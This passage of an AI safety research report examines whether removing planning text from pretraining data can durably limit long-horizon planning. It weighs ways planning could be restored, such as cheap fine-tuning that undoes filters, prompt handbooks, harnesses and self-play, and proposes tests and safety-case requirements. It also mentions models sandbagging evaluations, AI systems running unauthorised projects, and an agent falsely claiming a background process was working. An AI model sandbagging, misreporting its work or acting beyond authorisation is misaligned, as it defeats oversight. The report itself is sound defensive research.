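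This supports the short-episode argument. The models had learned from ordinary text, which is full of other people's plans, and practice on single steps still didn't make them reliable over long chains. But the tasks listed every operation in order, so the models only had to carry out a plan, not make one. A model with the same weakness might still write a good plan for someone else to carry out.

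The result also makes the definition of a short episode more important. A software agent can take dozens of dependent actions in ten minutes, and practice on only 5 to 10 steps helped with chains several times as long. To get the protection that single-step practice seems to offer, a developer would have to limit the number of dependent steps as well as the time. That would rule out much of the training that makes coding agents useful.

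### Fine-tuning on the removed text

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Three teams have tested whether it can undo a filter, and their conclusions sound very different. EleutherAI describes its filtered models as resistant to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biology text. Rathi and Radford found that undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing "unlearning", a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's predictions of viral proteins with $47 to $79 worth of computing.

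The results conflict less than they seem to. EleutherAI was mainly comparing filtering with safeguards that developers add after pretraining, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred fine-tuning steps. Ten thousand steps is far more than that, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50.

The amounts of computation are also similar. At six operations per parameter per token, EleutherAI's longest run took about 13 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). The 3-billion-parameter protein model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs to recover fully. EleutherAI's runs may have stopped before a full recovery, although biology questions and protein predictions are too different to compare closely.

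Rathi and Radford's figure of 13 is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much text recovery takes. It also applies only to token removal. Undoing loss masking took three times as much text as undoing the unlearning method, and undoing document filtering took only one and a half times as much. The result for document filtering is discouraging because it is the more practical choice for planning. These ratios may understate the difference between filtering and unlearning, because Rathi and Radford measured how much text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The unlearned model regained much of its ability almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually.

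The teams also disagree about larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. This may be because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave all their protein models the same amount. Either way, larger models in the protein study needed more training to recover.

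The main obstacle to fine-tuning a model on weapons knowledge may be finding suitable text. EleutherAI notes that the biology collection it used was part of a project that cost over $200,000, and that genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Text on planning is easy to get, since anyone can buy books on strategy, download project records or have another model write examples.

By a rough calculation, the computing might cost very little. At the protein study's prices, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, about the most that the largest protein model could have needed, would cost around $1,800. Fine-tuning it on 8.3 million tokens, the amount that changed how much Llama gained from practice, would cost about $12. Nobody has shown that training on either number of tokens would restore long-range planning.

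A developer might restore some planning ability by accident. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the correlation between its predictions and measurements of viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 percent of the gap with an unfiltered model that hadn't had this training. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. But EleutherAI's filtered models didn't regain knowledge of biological threats when fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

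Planning probably resembles the protein case more than the Wikipedia one, because many ordinary fine-tuning examples show someone pursuing a goal. According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), developers of agents for long tasks typically fine-tune them on examples before starting reinforcement learning. Keeping the reinforcement learning episodes short would not prevent planning from being learned in that earlier stage. Keeping the fine-tuning examples short might help, because models that He and colleagues fine-tuned on worked solutions did well at the lengths they had seen but much worse on longer tasks. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune it on whatever examples they like.

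### A handbook in the prompt

A model can use information it is given without having learned it in training. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 summaries of biology papers of the kind its filter removed. A language model wrote a multiple-choice question about each summary, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they could read the summaries.

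A filtered model could probably get planning knowledge from a handbook. For example, it could use the facts that a city takes nine months to approve a building and that the architect must apply before hiring contractors to make a schedule. The model could probably understand the handbook, because a planning filter would leave nearly all ordinary words in the corpus. In medicine, by contrast, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models almost always misused medical terms that appeared in a question.

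General habits are harder to supply. A handbook can include advice to change course when a step fails, but the model still has to detect the failure and come up with an alternative. EleutherAI's questions required only finding a fact in a short passage, so they are weak evidence about whether a model can follow advice over hundreds of steps. Worked examples might help more than advice, because models can often learn a procedure from a few examples in the prompt.

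EleutherAI partly blocked this route with circuit breaking, a kind of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Models with this safeguard resisted answering the biology questions even when given the summary. The safeguard failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied documents. For planning, it might also be unusable, because a model that couldn't process plans would struggle with recipes and its users' instructions.

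Training a model on short episodes doesn't affect what text enters its context later. Any product that searches the web or opens a customer's files can bring in a planning handbook, and a company that wants help with a business plan will supply the plan. EleutherAI suggests letting only trusted users connect a model to sensitive documents. That could work for a database on viruses, but it would be hard to do for strategy guides because they are so widely available.

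### Programs that keep the plan

Developers usually run AI agents inside a program, often called a harness, that passes text between the model and its tools. According to *The Horizon Gap*, success on long tasks depends on this whole system, not on any single part of it. A simple harness for long tasks could work like this:

1. Store the goal and ask the model to divide it into tasks.
2. Give the model one task at a time, with a summary of the work so far.
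3. Test the result, and repeat the task if it fails.
4. After every few tasks, ask the model whether the plan needs to change.

The harness, rather than the model, stores the goal, keeps the tasks in order and continues after a failure. Each request to the model is short, so a model trained entirely on short episodes would suit this arrangement well. The arrangement would also avoid much of the weakness that He and colleagues found, because the harness carries the results from one step to the next. If the model made a mistake on 1 percent of steps and the harness caught nine in ten of those mistakes, the chance of completing 30 steps would rise from 74 to 97 percent.

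The model would still have to divide up the goal and judge whether the plan was working, and a filter might have weakened its ability to do either. For familiar projects, a person could write the list of tasks in advance. A construction company could put its standard schedule into the harness, and the model would need to plan only within each task. Nobody could prepare a list like that for a new kind of project, or for competing against a rival who keeps changing tactics.

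A program could also search for a plan itself, if the model predicted what each action would lead to. Such predictions need some knowledge of the world but no habit of planning. However, with ten possible actions at each of nine steps, there are a billion sequences, so the program would need good judgement, from the model or a person, about which to ignore. This kind of search is therefore more practical for games and logistics than for politics.

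A developer who keeps episodes short would very likely build a harness, since that is the obvious way to sell a short-horizon model for long work. Customers could build one if the developer didn't. No one seems to have measured how much of a filtered model's planning a harness could replace.

### Self-play without human text

In self-play, a system makes its own training material, usually by competing against itself or setting itself problems. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. *LongZero* (2026) traces later work on language models back to it. Go rewards moves whose benefits come much later, so AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can learn to plan in at least one setting without reading anyone's plans.

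Go is a very favourable setting because the rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games. A program can't practise company mergers this way without an accurate simulation of companies and regulators. Two models could negotiate with each other, but they might learn tactics that work only on models.

Similar methods for language models often start from a model already trained on a lot of human text. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model generates problems whose answers a computer can check, then learns by solving them. No human writes the problems, but the method doesn't show what a model could learn if it had never been trained on human text.

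Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started with two untrained networks instead. One wrote short programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The first network earned rewards for programs whose output extended what the second had recently been learning, so the material became harder as the second improved. The first network soon began writing programs that produced the Fibonacci numbers and other familiar sequences.

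The second network became better at predicting English text, music and images, although it had never trained on any of them. It also learned to pick up rules from examples in its prompt, and with enough examples it could reverse a string of symbols almost perfectly. Networks trained on the output of randomly chosen programs showed little sign of this ability.

The researchers distinguish structure that many kinds of data share, which a model can learn from self-play, from facts about a particular world, which it can't. This is close to the distinction between planning patterns and planning knowledge. Self-play might teach a model to break problems into parts or keep track of intermediate results, but not how long a city takes to approve a building. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, since the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters and the researchers did not test planning.

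Self-play appeals to developers because it supplies practice without human labour. Most of the problems can be short, so a developer who keeps episodes short might see no conflict in using it. But a system that selects problems just beyond its current ability could gradually make them longer unless the developer sets a limit. A time limit alone might not be enough, because a fast computer can play a 200-move game in seconds.

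### Which routes short episodes close

In this table, "closed" means that keeping training episodes short would by itself prevent the route from restoring long-range planning.

| Route | Main evidence | Do short episodes close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards on long tasks | No gain after mostly poor plans, but a clear gain after an equal mixture (Men and colleagues) | Yes, by definition |
| Outcome rewards on short tasks | Single-step practice barely helped with chains (He and colleagues), but practice on up to five steps improved long tasks after an equal mixture (Men and colleagues) | Only partly, and more fully if episodes have very few steps |
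| Distillation | Average success rose from 15.2 to 33.8 percent, but only to 5.3 percent on long tasks (Men and colleagues) | No, it depends on the teacher |
| Fine-tuning | Full recovery of viral predictions for under 80 dollars of computing (Maiwald and colleagues) | No |
| Supplied documents | Filtered models used withheld facts when they could read them (EleutherAI) | No |
| External programs | A harness can carry a long task through a short context (*The Horizon Gap*), but no one has tried this with a filtered model | No |
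| Self-play | Planning in Go without human games, and general structure without human text (Cowsik and colleagues) | Only if the limit covers steps as well as time |

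## How to test a planning filter and judge the result

The most direct way to test a filter is to train several models from scratch on different versions of one corpus and measure how well each model plans. EleutherAI's experiments on biological threats are a reasonable guide to the scale. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, each run would cost about $32,000. Three runs on each of five versions of the corpus would cost a little under half a million dollars, not counting the classifier, later training and testing.

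### Five versions of one model

| Version | Text removed | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | | |
| Random removal | Random passages, as much text as the broad filter removes | Unfiltered | The effect of having less text |
| Narrow filter | Pages mainly about strategy, negotiation, management or campaigns | Unfiltered | The effect of losing planning as a subject |
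| Broad filter | Every passage in which someone pursues a goal through dependent steps | Random removal | The effect of losing planning text in particular |
| Broad filter with a dose | The same, except for a measured sample put back | Broad filter | The effect of planning text that a filter misses |

The comparison between the broad filter and random removal matters most. A broad filter that removed a fifth of the corpus would leave 440 billion tokens, and a model might do worse on long tasks because it trained on less text. The random-removal model trains on the same amount of text, so any difference between the two should come from which text the filter removed. The random passages should be about as long as the flagged ones, because gaps in the middle of documents may also hurt performance. The narrow filter removes so little text that it hardly needs a control like this.

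The dose is a random sample of the removed planning text, put back in place of an equal amount of other text. In the crafting tasks, a few thousand longer plans were enough to teach a model much of what it had lacked. If a dose of 5 percent restored most of the lost ability, a useful filter would have to catch nearly all planning text. But the dose adds to the planning text the classifier missed, so with 90 percent recall, a 5 percent dose raises the amount in the corpus only from 10 to 14.5 percent of the original. The researchers should therefore estimate recall first and choose a dose that at least doubles the remaining planning text.

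The filters have to cover the mid-training mixture too, and agent transcripts should stay out of all five versions. Every model then gets the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on short tasks, such as those with at most three dependent steps and an automatically checked result. These tasks must be easy enough for the weakest model to succeed sometimes, because a model that always fails learns nothing from such rewards. Testing before and after this stage would show whether practice on short tasks restores long-range planning by itself.

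### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

A model with a few billion parameters would fail most realistic long tasks whether or not its training data was filtered, so the main test should use puzzles that a computer can generate and check, ranging from one step to 50 or more.

The crafting tasks are a good template, but they need one change. The models in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* had to remember the recipes from training, so a failure could mean that a model had forgotten a recipe or that it couldn't plan. With newly invented rules printed in the prompt, every model has the same knowledge. Each puzzle can then come in three forms:

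1. The model gets the rules and has to find a plan and carry it out.
2. The model gets the rules and a correct plan, and only has to carry it out.
3. The model has to take a single step.

A filtered model that falls behind only on the first form has probably become worse at choosing what to do. One that also falls behind on the second has trouble carrying out plans, and one that fails the third may not understand the rules.

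The second form matters because models often fail long tasks even when they know what to do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with numbers attached, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked them to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when it answered without writing out its reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the 15th turn.

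Unfamiliar rules are useful in a test, but replacing familiar words can distort the results. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced the words for the blocks' positions in block-stacking puzzles, without changing the possible moves or the best solutions. A language model then produced valid plans for 40 percent of the puzzles, down from 67.5 percent. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible moves.

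Weaker models lose a larger share of their score under this kind of change. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) replaced every name in 360 planning problems with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 245 solved problems to 231, GPT-5's from 205 to 152, and GPT-4.1's from 20 to zero. The small models in a pilot would probably perform more like GPT-4.1, so the puzzles should describe their invented rules in ordinary words.

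The puzzles also need new rules, because a model can recognise a familiar puzzle under new names. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight disguised problem types from their structure, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes.

To compare puzzles of equal difficulty, the researchers can have a search program find the shortest solution to each. The search becomes slow for long puzzles, but Debnath and colleagues found that a decades-old planning formula ranked unsolved puzzles almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.93 with the true order. They checked this only on puzzles their search program could solve within 12 steps.

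The puzzles would barely test planning knowledge, the main thing a narrow filter removes. The pilot therefore also needs short everyday tasks, such as preparing for a lease negotiation, each run with and without a page of relevant facts. If the page closes the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, the filtered model lacked knowledge. Separate tests of code, mathematics and story comprehension would measure how much the filter weakens other abilities.

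### Small errors over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

Setting *s* to 0.5 gives the even-odds horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

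| Success per step | Even-odds horizon | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 82% | 37% |
| 98% | 34 steps | 67% | 13% |
| 95% | 14 steps | 36% | 0.6% |

A filter that lowered success per step from 99 to 98 percent would halve the length of task a model could complete at a given success rate. On a test of only 100-step tasks, a model that got 95 percent of its steps right would fail almost every task and appear unable to plan. Researchers should therefore report success per step as well as success on whole tasks. For a puzzle, they can count a move as wrong if it doesn't reduce the minimum number of moves left to solve it.

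The formula assumes that the risk of a mistake stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects itself. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as tasks went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Seeing earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

Data on realistic tasks are harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure per unit of task length. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a ratio of only a fourth to a sixth. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a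 task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a test carry a 1 percent risk of failure at each step and the other half carry 10 percent. Although the risk is constant within every task, the average risk at the next step falls from 5.5 percent at the start to about 2 percent after 20 steps, because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed.

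Zhao recommends running each task several times and at several lengths. This is easy with generated puzzles, because the researchers could extend one puzzle from 5 steps to 10, 20 and 40. They could then compare the results with a prediction based on the model's success rate per step. If a filtered model matched the prediction, it would have become slightly less reliable everywhere. If it did much worse, it would have a particular problem with length, which is what the filter is meant to cause.

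### How many puzzles and training runs

With 160 puzzles per model, as in each group of crafting tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 160) ≈ 0.056,

and 1.96 times this is about 11 points. Any smaller difference could easily be chance. A true difference would have to be about 16 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. To detect a 5-point difference equally reliably, the researchers would need about 1,570 puzzles per model. They can generate that many cheaply, and giving every model the same puzzles would reduce the noise further.

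Testing on more puzzles can't remove the differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same text can end up with different abilities because they started from different random weights or saw the text in a different order. If scores for the same version varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers with three runs per version could establish only differences of more than about 11 points between two versions. Estimating the variation from all 15 runs together would lower that threshold to about 9 points. The researchers should therefore decide in advance which comparison matters most and how large a loss they care about.

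### Benchmarks for larger models

A developer testing a filter on a much larger model could also use realistic long tasks. The best tasks are neither too hard nor too easy for an unfiltered model, but several recent tests are one or the other.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Only three models finished with more than the million dollars they started with, and none did as well as a simple program following fixed rules. A filter might make little visible difference to a model that would go bankrupt without it. *StoreBench* (2026) simulates a year of running an online store. Four models scored about 0.97, close to the maximum, so a moderate loss of planning ability might not show there either.

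*StoreBench* also includes short tasks, and models ranked differently on those than over the full year. Muse Spark 1.2 came last on the short tasks with 0.387 but scored 0.862 over the year. The two tests used different agent software, which may explain some of the change. Still, a developer can't assume that a filtered model's results on short tasks will predict its results on long ones.

The football simulation in Wang, Gao and colleagues' *FM-Bench* (2026) may be more suitable. A model manages a club for 20 simulated years, with 340 to 400 decision points. Each one starts a new conversation, so the model has to pass on its plans in a notebook. All 15 models tested finished, and their scores differed enough to rank them, with Claude Fable 5 first. The test also records habits that seem close to planning. Better models renewed contracts well before the deadline and cut back on slow investments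 as the end of the simulation approached. All the clubs and players are invented, so memorised football facts don't help, although a general understanding of how clubs work still does.

*PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests replanning more directly. A model has to work out unstated intermediate goals and find software tools that lead to them. In one mode, the test disrupts some useful routes but leaves the task solvable, so the model has to find another one.

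Tests of ordinary professional work have fewer very long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people at least eight hours. With so few long tasks, its estimates for strong models are imprecise.

### How a test could mislead

Men and colleagues conclude from their crafting models that a score near zero doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, since it may know how to solve a task but rarely do so. Before concluding that a filtered model can't plan, researchers should try worked examples, many more attempts, and brief fine-tuning on similar puzzles. They should also tune the prompts separately for each model, because prompts developed on the unfiltered model could favor it.

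Some failures have little to do with planning or knowledge. In four of nine attempts at the *StoreBench* year, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a background process was running the store and waited instead of acting. It averaged about 0.1 on those attempts and 0.799 on the other five. Someone who looked only at its overall average of 0.496 could mistake an occasional misunderstanding for mediocre planning, but reading the transcripts would catch this.

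The hardest problem is applying the results to leading models, which can be more than a hundred times larger than the one in the proposed pilot. The researchers could train smaller versions, with one and three billion parameters, to see whether the filter's effect grows with size, as it did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. But a trend over such a small range may not continue in much larger models. An apparent inability can also disappear quickly. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 solved none of the ordinary planning problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205.

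### What a safety argument would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. A developer relying on a planning filter would make an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a claim that a system can't do something even without safeguards.

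Most inability arguments rely on tests. In a footnote, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions arguing instead from knowledge of how developers built the system. For example, GPT-2's design and training data are enough to show that it can't process sound. The same kind of argument is much harder to make about planning, because a filtered model still trains on proofs, stories and whatever planning text the classifier missed. Filtering can make a low score on a planning test more believable, but developers still need to run the test.

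The developer would first have to try hard to draw the ability out. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that a model fail the relevant tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that fine-tuning reliably reveal what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, tools and training examples until further work brings little gain, and having independent reviewers read the records. They also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the system does badly on, so outsiders should choose or check the tasks. With a very capable model, the developer would also need evidence that it wasn't underperforming on purpose.

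Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret for a filtered model, because fine-tuning can teach planning as well as reveal an existing ability to plan. Comparing how quickly filtered and unfiltered models improve would help separate these effects. For a model with public weights the distinction hardly matters, because anyone could do the same fine-tuning.

The model's tested ability would also need to be well below the dangerous level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument that divides danger into specific "red lines" and offers evidence that a system doesn't cross them. For planning, a red line could be the ability to run an unauthorised project for a week without help. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting such thresholds low, so that somewhat better results in real use wouldn't make the system dangerous. The margin also has to allow for measurement error. In the METR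 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee reports, the upper figure was more than five times the central one. If a filtered model's score were equally uncertain, even its upper figure would need to fall below the red line.

The tests would have to cover every way the model could recover planning, from fine-tuning to harnesses, alone and in combination. How much the developer has to prove depends on who controls the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the argument that a system can't cause serious harm, however people modify or use it, from the argument that it could, but its developer restricts it. If fine-tuning can restore planning, the developer can make only the second argument. The developer must then also show that nobody will modify the model dangerously or steal its weights, so the safety case no longer rests on the filter alone.

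Finally, the argument needs an expiry date. *Safety Cases* requires the inability to last for the whole period of deployment, even as people modify the system. Suppose the danger begins with projects that take a person 40 hours, and the upper estimate for the filtered model is 5 hours. If we assume that better tools and fine-tuning data double the model's horizon every six months, it would reach the dangerous level after three doublings, or 18 months. The developer might then set the argument to expire after nine months, with an earlier review if a major new tool appears. Goemans and colleagues also ask for a plan to take a system offline if its safety case fails. A developer can't take published weights offline, so their safety margin would have to last as long as people might use them.

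### Four possible results

The pilot would be informative only if the unfiltered model solved a fair share of the long puzzles. If it did, the results might follow one of these patterns.

| Result | What the researchers could claim | What they could not claim |
|---|---|---|
| The broad filter and random removal give similar scores on long puzzles | This filter has no large effect on general planning in models of this size | No filter could work |
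| The narrow filter lowers scores on everyday tasks in the filtered subjects, but neither filter affects the puzzles | Filtering removes useful planning knowledge | The filtered model is bad at planning in general |
| The broad filter lowers scores on long puzzles, but the dose or the short-episode training restores most of the loss | Planning text helps to teach planning | A filter with realistic errors, followed by ordinary training, would keep a model from planning |
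| The broad filter lowers scores on long puzzles, and the loss survives the dose, the short-episode training and deliberate attempts to reverse it | Filtering can durably weaken planning in models of this size | A leading model trained on similarly filtered text would be safe |

The last result would justify a larger trial. A developer could cite it in a safety case, but would still have to rerun the tests on the model it planned to release, with the tools and documents its users would have.
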